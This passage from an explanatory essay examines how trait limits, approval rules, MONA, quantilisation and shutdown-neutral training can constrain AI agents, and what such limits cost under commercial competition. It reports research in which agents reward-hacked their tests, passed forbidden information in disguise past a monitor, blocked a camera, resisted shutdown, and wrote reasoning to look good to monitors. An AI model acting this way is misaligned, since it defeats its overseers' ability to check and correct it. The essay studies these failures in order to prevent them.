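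Ordinary safety training has had mixed effects on how often models reason about grading or oversight. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, o3's rate of such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible programming task, the rate of such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the first test or only stopped mentioning it. The possibility that it only stopped mentioning oversight is a reason not to penalise such statements directly. According to the overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of two models, Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

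A better experiment would measure both kinds of knowledge before and after the change. For the invoice agent, researchers could check how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how often it exceeds its permissions, how many fraudulent invoices it catches and how well it recognises tests. If only its recognition of tests got worse, that would be evidence against the claim that useful and useless self-knowledge can't be separated. If the agent also missed more fraud, a buyer might prefer it to stay suspicious.

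### A model that leaves itself out

Ngo's forecaster, whose detailed model of the world doesn't include itself, would avoid the problem more completely. It could be valuable wherever a prediction doesn't affect the thing predicted, such as the weather or a protein's shape. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which has no built-in knowledge of its situation, is a broader design of this kind.

Such a model is less useful when people act on its answers.

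**Example – Forecasting demand for tables**

Customers want to buy 100 of the furniture company's tables a month. A model forecasts sales of 80, so the company makes 80 and sells them all, which makes the forecast look exactly right. The model learns from the sales record and forecasts 80 again, and the company keeps losing 20 sales a month.

A model that accounted for the fact that its own forecast had restricted production would treat 80 as a minimum. Staff could instead record how many customers left without a table and have the model forecast that demand.

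The second remedy adds the missing self-knowledge to the data. This works because there is only one effect to track and the company knows what it is. An agent that edits files and moves money has many more effects. Ordinary code could subtract pending payments from the bank balance, but someone would have to write a similar correction for everything else the agent changes.

A general language model is also a poor starting point for such a product, because its training text contains many descriptions of AI. A developer would probably have to train on narrower data, as the makers of scientific models already do. The success of those models shows that customers will buy a system without self-awareness. It is little evidence that they would pay extra for its absence, because they buy the models for other reasons, such as a shipping company's need to forecast storms.

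## How a product can limit one trait, and what the limit costs

A storm-forecasting model lacks self-awareness because its developers had no need to give it any. General models usually have more of some traits than their buyers' work requires. Buyers can respond with a cap, a deliberate upper limit on one trait. A company can build a cap into the software around a model, or a developer can train it into the model itself. A cap is worthwhile if the accidents it prevents would have cost more than the work it prevents and the staff time it takes up.

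### Limits in the software around the model

The furniture company could limit its invoice agent in several ways without changing the model:

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves alone | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps per invoice | How long a plan the agent can carry out | How far ahead it thinks | Invoices that need more work |
| £5,000 of payments a day | The size of a day's mistakes | Every trait | Prompt payment on busy days |
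| Approval before important actions | Autonomy | Every trait | Staff time |
| No memory between sessions | Coherence between runs | Coherence within a run | Corrections that staff have to repeat |
| Email, ledger and bank only | The range of tasks it can do | The model's other skills | Jobs that need another tool |
| No news of plans to replace it | A little of its self-awareness | Knowledge of its tools and permissions | Very little |

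A step limit creates little extra work if most jobs are short. If the limit is 20 steps and nine out of ten invoices need no more than that, 30 of the month's 300 go to a clerk, who spends about an hour on them. The limit also stops a stuck agent before it wastes the afternoon. But it doesn't restrict how far ahead the agent plans, because the agent could use all 20 steps to plan next year's payments.

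Removing memory has a less obvious drawback. An agent without memory forgets that one supplier quotes prices before tax, so a clerk has to tell it again. If staff repeat five such corrections a day, at a minute each, they spend nearly two hours a month on them. Removing memory also gives some protection against drift, since a bad habit from one run can't carry over to the next. A company could keep most of the benefit of memory by having a person write the agent's notes file.

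None of these settings makes the agent pursue results less strongly. An agent trying hard enough to match an invoice can invent a delivery record in far fewer than 20 steps.

### Setting autonomy separately from ability

Approval rules limit autonomy, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's framework has five levels of it, each named after the user's role. The same invoice agent could work at any of them:

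| User's role | How the agent handles invoices |
|---|---|
| Operator | A clerk runs the process and asks the agent to read a total or find a record |
| Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share out the invoices, and the clerk can take over any of them |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the clerk for advice and preferences |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
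| Observer | The clerk can read the log and press an emergency stop, but nothing else |

The framework separates an agent's autonomy from its tools, so a company can take away the web browser without reducing how long the agent works alone, or add approvals without changing what it could do.

The framework also includes a test of how much human help an agent needs. A tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on some tasks without help. If the agent fails, the tester adds approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. If the invoice agent passes with approvals alone, it doesn't need a clerk to discuss every plan as well, though the company may still want the extra control. In some work, more human involvement could lower the quality, because people make mistakes when the material is too complex for them.

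A lower level of a trait doesn't always mean less risk. In one of the framework's examples, one agent can earn money alone, while another fails without a person's approval. If the second agent needs only a simple approval, the two are about equally risky.

### What approval costs

**Example – Approving the month-end accounts**

The invoice agent takes 200 actions to close the month's accounts. A person who spends 15 seconds approving each one needs 50 minutes. If software picks out the riskiest 5% for approval, the person has ten actions to approve and finishes in two and a half minutes.

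These figures don't include the time the agent spends waiting for approval. If the person takes five minutes to notice each request, the ten approvals delay the agent by another 50 minutes. That hardly matters for accounts that are due in three days, but it would matter a good deal to a customer waiting on the phone.

A person who reviews fewer actions can also catch more mistakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's framework warns about rubber-stamping, where people stop paying attention and approve everything. Suppose four of the 200 actions are harmful. A person who has to read all 200 may get bored and catch only half of the harmful ones, or two. A person who reads only the ten that the software selects may catch 90% of the harmful ones among them, which is 2.7 on average if the software selected three of the four. At these catch rates, selective approval catches more whenever the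 selection includes more than about 56% of the harmful actions (0.5 / 0.9).

The software therefore has to recognise risky actions, and the framework lists this as an unsolved problem. A payment of £40,000 is easy to flag, but a small edit to a supplier's bank details looks routine and could misdirect every later payment.

Experienced users of Claude Code, as mentioned earlier, loosen this limit for themselves more often than newer users do.

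### Rewarding one step at a time

Settings around a model don't change what training has taught it to pursue. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes the training itself. This method resembles the suggestion in the debate over Soares's post that a supervisor should rate each hour of a long job.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a step according to

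reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA replaces the later rewards with a person's or another model's judgement:

reward for this step + overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why they are a good idea.

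**Example – Writing the checks before doing the work**

An agent first writes the checks that a payment run has to pass, then prepares the run. If it writes easy checks, it scores 0.7 for that step and 1 for the run, which passes them all. If it writes thorough checks, it scores 0.8 for that step but 0.6 for the run, which fails some of them.

Ordinary training favours the easy checks, which score 1.7 against 1.4 for the thorough ones. Training the first step with MONA uses only 0.7 for the easy checks and 0.8 for the thorough ones, so it favours the thorough checks.

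MONA limits how much an agent chooses actions by their results, because the agent gets no reward for results that arrive after the current step. It also limits planning depth, but only for plans the overseer wouldn't understand or approve. It doesn't limit the agent's range of tasks or its knowledge of itself.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where ordinary training teaches an agent to cheat over several steps. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

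Another Gemini 1.5 Flash agent had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. The data was built so that nationality always matched the right answer and cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training learned to pass nationality on in a disguised form and scored higher than it could have honestly. The MONA agent scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

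The last test used a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. The MONA agent, which looked one step ahead, pushed in one box. Counting rewards over a longer period during training tended to improve performance, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. If the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent needed a longer period to do the job well. Even with very poor forecasts, some settings gave good performance without cheating.

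In the programming test, the cap improved the product on the measure a customer would care about. But in all three settings, ordinary training could find a way to cheat. Where the score is accurate and there is no cheat to find, MONA should do worse, because it rules out good strategies that no overseer would have recognised. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game went, so an overseer would probably have given it a low score.

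They don't give a figure for this loss, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can mostly detect and correct cheating. They recommend it for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) is more positive, and says that short-sighted training avoids optimising over long periods without harming performance over shorter ones. Such training would suit an agent that matches invoices better than one that moves the accounts to new software.

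MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also removes only the incentive from this part of training. Ngo has questioned the value of short-sighted training because a model might still learn to pursue its own aims within a run.

### Picking a good option instead of the best

Another way to limit how much an agent chooses actions by their results is to make it try less hard for the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. An expected-utility maximiser might crash the market if its utility function didn't account for crashes.

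Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the quantilization rule. The agent ranks a collection of actions people have taken in the same situation by their score. It keeps the top fraction, q, and chooses from those at random, in proportion to how often people took each one. If q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches 0, the agent behaves more like a maximiser limited to actions people have taken.

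The agent is therefore never more than 1/q times as likely as people are to take any particular action. If side effects that the score leaves out can only be harmful, then

expected harm ≤ average harm when people do the task / q

**Example – Choosing a delivery plan**

The furniture company has 1,000 delivery plans that its staff have used equally often. The lowest-scoring plan saves £1, the next saves £2, and so on up to £1,000. One plan also causes £20,000 of damage that the score doesn't include, an average of £20 per plan. Nobody knows which plan it is, and in the worst case it is the highest-scoring one.

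| Method | Average saving | Expected harm in the worst case | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate staff (q = 1) | £500 | £20 | £480 |
| Choose from the top 10% (q = 0.1) | £950 | £200 | £750 |
| Choose from the top 1% (q = 0.01) | £995 | £2,000 | −£1,005 |
| Always take the top plan | £1,000 | £20,000 | −£19,000 |

With q at 0.1, the company gives up only 5% of the highest possible saving and reduces the expected damage by 99%. The company would give up much more if one brilliant plan saved £50,000, because the rule treats brilliant and disastrous plans the same way, and the agent would choose the brilliant plan only once in 100 times.

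According to the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization*, no other method gets a higher score with the same guarantee. So if a company decides that its agent may be at most ten times as likely as its staff to take any given action, it should quantilise with q at 0.1.

Quantilisation doesn't limit an agent's planning depth, since the options can be long and complicated plans. It does limit flexibility, because the agent can only choose from the collection. In this way it resembles Grace's AI that runs a shop roughly as a person in that role would. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. The furniture company could use its years of delivery plans, but no such collection exists for successful cures for ageing.

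The guarantee also depends on the effects that the score leaves out. Carey proves that if these effects could be hugely good as well as hugely bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If there is a limit on how bad they can be but not on how good, either imitation or maximisation has the best guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisation on three simple games with deliberately faulty scores. In a pinball game, for instance, a maximiser could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games by the measure Carey cared about. Compared with agents that only imitated people, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 did substantially better in a game about a hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The paper's abstract says that quantilisation outperformed the baselines, which is accurate only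 for the comparison with maximisers.

Google DeepMind doesn't expect this family of methods to be worth the loss in performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that making agents optimise less strongly would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts planning and execution even where nothing is wrong.

### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

An agent that wants to finish a job has a reason to avoid being switched off, as Bostrom argued. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing that reason while leaving the agent's other aims unchanged. "POST" stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent can prefer one week-long trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a week-long trajectory and a month-long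 one.

Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, a person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single scale of value fits those choices, because pistachio would have to rank equal to both kinds of mint.

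This limits coherence, because the agent can't rank every outcome on one scale. Agents with gaps in their preferences can lose money to a clever dealer, as the purchasing agent did with its timber. Thornley replies that an agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, without filling the gaps. The proposal doesn't limit goal scale or planning depth. Thornley's test case is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and Thornley claims only that this agent would let people switch it off. The agent could still do a lot of damage before anyone switched it off.

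In practice, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it runs, but it may be able to change the odds of running for a longer or shorter time. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, a POST agent would act as if it couldn't affect those odds.

**Example – An agent that might stop on Monday or Friday**

The furniture company is equally likely to switch off its sales agent on Monday or Friday. If the agent just does its work, it earns £100 by Monday or £500 by Friday. It could instead spend £20 to raise its chance of running until Friday to 90%.

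An expected-utility maximiser spends the £20 because this raises its expected payoff from 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 500 = £300 to 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 480 = £440. Thornley's agent ignores the chances and just adds the two possible payoffs. Spending the £20 would lower that total from 100 + 500 = £600 to 80 + 480 = £560, so the agent does its work instead.

By the same reasoning, the agent wouldn't spend £1 just to renew the server contract that keeps it running. The company would have to do that itself, unless the agent also aimed to follow an instruction to renew the contract.

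To train such agents, researchers put each one in the same situation many times and give it less reward for repeating the same length of run. They also keep it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so it can't simply alternate and has to choose at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use the formula

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected / most coins available in a run of that length)

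where λ is a number below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current attempt and k is how many lengths are available. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent chose the long run in its first two attempts, it gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times the normal reward for the short run.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports an earlier test of the method on simple agents in a grid. Cullen and colleagues trained more advanced agents on many small grids, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. On grids the agents hadn't seen before, those with the new reward scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for agents trained in the ordinary way with two different algorithms. The ordinary agents were more useful on their training grids, so the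 random choices may have helped by preventing the agents from memorising them.

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the problem. The ordinary model pressed the delay button in all 1,000 test cases. The model with the new reward pressed it in 436 and always took the best coin available for the length it chose. Both models therefore scored the maximum for usefulness, though the one with the new reward took significantly longer to reach that score.

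That usefulness score leaves out one loss because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes, it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. In one of the paper's sample problems, a long run offers a coin worth 4 and a short run offers a coin worth 2. An agent that chose the long run 43.6% of the time would collect 2.87 on average, 28% less than an agent that always chose it, but would still get a perfect usefulness score. Thornley expects agents to avoid most of this loss in realistic settings, where they can't simply pick a length, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested that.

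The evidence on shutdown is encouraging but limited. In 100 written scenarios, the ordinary model chose to influence its human overseer 91% of the time, and the model with the new reward did so 47% of the time. The second result is close to chance, and an agent that fully met Thornley's stronger condition should never have done it. A LessWrong post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports later results with two other models, which could give something up to influence when they were shut down. The average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

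### When capped parts make an uncapped whole

Each of these caps applies to one part of a product, such as a run, an agent or a single choice. A product may combine many such parts, and it can have a trait that every part lacks.

Suppose each run of an agent is limited to 50 steps and has no memory. If the harness saves a list of unfinished work and gives it to the next run, 20 runs make up one job of 1,000 steps with a lasting aim. The list restores the coherence that the memory limit removed. Developers ordinarily build agents for long jobs this way, so this can happen without any ill intent. Similarly, ten agents that may each pay out £5,000 a day can together pay out £50,000 a day.

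Autonomy ratings have the same problem. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's framework, an agent's "user" can be another AI, so an agent that asks a second agent to approve every action has low autonomy even if no person is involved. That rating is correct for the first agent but would mislead a buyer about how autonomous the pair is.

Quantilisation's guarantee weakens with each separate choice. If q is 0.1, the agent can be at most ten times as likely as people to take a given action. If it quantilises three choices in a row, it can be up to 1,000 times (10 × 10 × 10) as likely to take a particular sequence of actions. Carey avoids this by treating an agent's entire strategy for a game as one choice. A company that did the same would need examples of entire jobs, which are much harder to collect than examples of single steps.

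Farquhar and colleagues found the problem when they repeated the loan application experiment with a different way of judging each rewritten application. The overseer gave the application to a second model, which was no longer being trained, and looked at the resulting decision instead of forecasting how useful the application would be. The first agent was still rewarded for one step only, yet it learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the second model. Its short-sighted training no longer helped, because the reward for that one step now included the outcome of the whole process.

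Thornley's proposal covers an agent's own preferences but not the software that runs it. If a harness restarts a neutral agent whenever it stops, the product keeps going even though the agent has no preference about whether it does. The company then needs a switch that stops the harness.

One response is to test and approve products as a whole. The Knight First Amendment Institute's framework proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. A certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. Each certificate would still describe only one agent, but the framework suggests that developers use the certificates to decide which agents to combine. It also warns that a system of only fully autonomous agents may be hard to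 steer and audit.

The furniture company can also set limits on the systems its agents share. If all ten agents pay from one bank account, the bank can enforce a total of £5,000 a day, however many agents there are and whatever notes they leave one another. This is more disruptive than a separate limit for each agent. When £8,000 of genuine bills fall due on the last Friday of the month, £3,000 of them have to wait for a person to approve them, even if every agent has done its job correctly.

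## Whether such limits hold under competition

The furniture company can hold back £3,000 of bills on a busy Friday without losing a customer. A developer that caps the model it sells takes a bigger risk, because buyers who dislike the cap can switch to a rival without one.

### When a firm can afford a cap

A firm that cares only about its own profit will keep a cap if

expected loss it would bear without the cap > profit it gives up by keeping the cap

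The expected loss is the extra chance of an accident without the cap, times the harm an accident does, times the share of that harm the firm must pay for.

**Example – An agent that stops when it is stuck**

A developer sells an invoice agent that stops and asks a clerk when a record is missing. Without this limit, the agent's chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm to customers, suppliers and banks would be 2 percentage points higher each year, so the limit prevents $20 million of expected harm a year. But some customers leave for a rival's agent that never stops to ask, which costs the developer $12 million a year in profit.

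| Situation | Loss the developer avoids | Profit it gives up | Does it keep the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for all the harm | $20m | $12m | Yes |
| Outsiders bear three-quarters of the harm | $5m | $12m | No |
| Outsiders bear three-quarters, but buyers pay $8m more for a predictable agent | $5m | $4m | Yes |
| Outsiders bear three-quarters, and a law makes every firm use the cap | $5m | $3m | Yes |

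With a law in force, unhappy customers have no uncapped agent to switch to, so the developer loses only those who go back to clerks. Without the law or the higher price, the developer would have to bear at least 60% of the harm ($12 million of $20 million a year) for the cap to pay for itself. If it bears only 25%, it gains $7 million a year by dropping the cap, while everyone else loses $15 million.

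A firm tends to bear a smaller share of the cost of larger accidents, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $100 million would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 billion accident. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its public share offering that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

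Some of the harm from an incident also falls on rivals. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and new regulation for all of them. A careful firm can't prevent that harm by limiting only its own model, so it has a reason to want its rivals' models limited too.

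A company can also choose to give weight to harm it won't have to pay for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. But this duty doesn't determine how much profit the company should give up for a stranger's safety.

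### How long a cap can go unmatched

A firm with a lead can keep a cap for a while without losing customers, because nobody else sells an equally capable agent. Suppose the developer in the example loses its $12 million at a steady $1 million a month. If rivals need four months to match its agent, it loses $8 million in the first year. If the developer bore half the harm, keeping the cap would avoid a $10 million loss, so it would keep the cap that year. If a rival could match the agent immediately, the developer would lose the full $12 million by keeping the cap, so it would drop it.

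Four months is also roughly how far open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Even if every leading company adopted the same cap, buyers who wanted an uncapped agent might wait only about that long. Makers of open models could adopt the cap too, but users can retrain a downloaded model to remove it. The estimate is for overall ability, so the wait could be longer or shorter for any one trait.

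Closed rivals may be even closer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading US developers usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. That is what the condition predicts, since a firm level with its rivals has more to lose by stopping alone.

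Companies did pause training later in the year, mostly after something had gone wrong. In August, the month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after further incidents.

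After an incident, a firm expects larger losses of its own from lawsuits, investigations and lost customer trust. Even a selfish firm might therefore pause until it had fixed the fault. A firm that cared about outsiders would do the same, so we can't infer from these pauses which motive mattered more.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which is the reasoning behind the last row of the table. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would need the cooperation of other companies, and in some cases governments, because some forms of coordination between rivals are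 legally difficult.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, the step that takes the least time. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. But he said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

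Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it asked everyone to slow down. A leader gives up less than its rivals if everyone slows down, so its support for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of sacrifice than delaying alone would be.

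Later in September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his evaluator plan. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that found the commitments too expensive could abandon them.

### A delay that one company made alone

By late October, Anthropic seemed unlikely to slow down unless others did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi took the prospectus to mean that the company would let evaluators in but would accept further measures only if they applied across the industry. On this reading, Anthropic also expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI.

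On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

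Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, and losing six weeks may now mean losing more progress than it once did. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 brings about as much progress as 12 weeks in late 2025.

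This is some evidence that a company will accept a disadvantage its rivals don't share, but outsiders can't easily check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month to protect a new model from theft, and Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares went on sale. Tech Trenches still believes the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

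Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock was joining a global index, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

Revenue doesn't show a clear cost either. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than the previous quarter. thezvi found even this disappointing and thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI, although OpenAI had paused training twice during those three months.

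However, revenue in the months of a training pause is a poor measure of what the pause costs, because customers keep using the existing models. The loss comes later, when the next model is released late. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion of revenue in six weeks. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $0.8 billion.

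### Delays and caps

Nearly all of these decisions delayed a whole model or a stage of its training. A delay uses up part of a firm's lead once, and the delayed model can still plan as deeply and pursue results as strongly as the developer intended. A cap limits the product for as long as it is on sale, so a rival can keep winning customers with an uncapped version. A company's willingness to wait six weeks is therefore weak evidence of whether it would sell an agent with a permanent limit on planning depth.

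OpenAI came closest to enforcing a limit on a trait when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model strayed outside its instructions, though it had a replacement ready within two months. Anthropic's review of its training environments and data may change how strongly its next model pursues results, but nobody outside the company can test that yet.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies once held back agents that could buy things on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. Much of that harm would have fallen on the companies' own customers, which made the limit easier to justify commercially. Even so, the limit didn't last, and developers have now built agents that pay bills.

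Some of the pressure on firms favours safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company spread to others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers, though less often. For the firm in the example to keep the cap, a reputation for caution would have to be worth more than $7 million a year. Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

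### Laws that would bind every company

Anthropic is trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait about 60 to 90 days after a large advance. This difference makes sense under competition, because a company loses less ground by waiting if its rivals have to wait too.

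Amodei's other proposals are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and powers to block a model whose safety doesn't match its abilities. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules. That would raise the share of harm a developer bears. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and agrees with him.

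These proposals mostly control when a company may train or use a model. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, more directly target a trait, long-term planning. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. An agent that plans far enough ahead could behave well during a test so that it is free to act later.

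The limit is mainly on planning depth. Cohen and colleagues propose enforcing it through compulsory reporting and controls on production. A regulator could track who had enough computing power to build a long-term planner, but measuring how far ahead the finished agent plans would be much harder. METR's time horizons don't measure this, and a developer could assemble a long-term planner from several systems that each plan only a short way ahead.

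*Position* (2025) argues that controls on computing power are a poor guide to the danger from agents, because much of an agent's ability can come from the computation it does while working. It proposes regulating agents by how many actions they can take in a row autonomously. A regulator could count the actions in an agent's log, but the count wouldn't show how deeply the agent planned. An agent that made a far-reaching plan and carried it out in three steps would have a much lower count than one that watched overnight for a supplier's reply.

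Mitchell and colleagues would also limit autonomy. They divide AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, a program only displays what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, which tools to use and how; and at the fourth, which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. They would forbid only the fifth level, because at the other four developers control the available code and can block dangerous actions.

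| Proposal | What it limits | How a regulator could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Planning depth | Reports from developers and controls on resources | Nobody can measure planning depth directly |
| *Position* | Autonomy | Counts of actions without a person | Long runs can involve very little planning |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Autonomy | Tests that an agent can't override its limits | Reliable tests don't yet exist |

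Mitchell and colleagues call for new ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits. Embedded evaluators could help by examining how a company trains its models and uses them internally. But thezvi writes that AI companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

As with an agent that cheats in training, the penalty has to make up for weak detection. Suppose the developer in the example could gain $12 million a year by secretly removing a compulsory cap, and would bear $5 million of the extra expected harm. Breaking the law would then pay unless

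chance of getting caught × fine > $7 million

The fine has to exceed $14 million if inspectors catch half of all offenders, and $140 million if they catch 5%. The larger fine might bankrupt a small developer before the regulator collected it all. A national law would also leave foreign companies free to sell uncapped agents, unless the country could keep them out of its market or agree on similar rules with other governments.

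### The benefits a limit would give up

In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of fully autonomous agents. Coding agents that write and run programs have since become one of the most commercially successful kinds of AI, so a ban on running new code would now remove something many customers pay for. A ban only on code that runs outside preset limits would leave most of that market intact, provided the limits held.

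Supporters of full autonomy argue that very capable AI could help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues, who list these arguments, reply that developers could pursue those benefits while people kept some control. Amodei opposes stopping AI development because he expects it to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Others think his proposals are too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

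A law therefore needs a different test from the one a firm would use. In the example, the cap prevents $20 million of expected harm a year. Making it compulsory would be worthwhile if customers and developers lost $15 million a year in benefits as a result, but not if they lost $30 million, even though no firm would lose customers to an uncapped rival.

The balance may differ from job to job. An accounts department would lose very little from a limit on long-term planning. The same limit might rule out an agent that could run a ten-year search for a new drug, and the lost benefit would be far larger and much harder to estimate. Cohen and colleagues' reason for a ban is also strongest for an agent with far-reaching goals. A rule about planning depth alone would treat that agent the same as one that plans for weeks just to move a company's accounts to new software.
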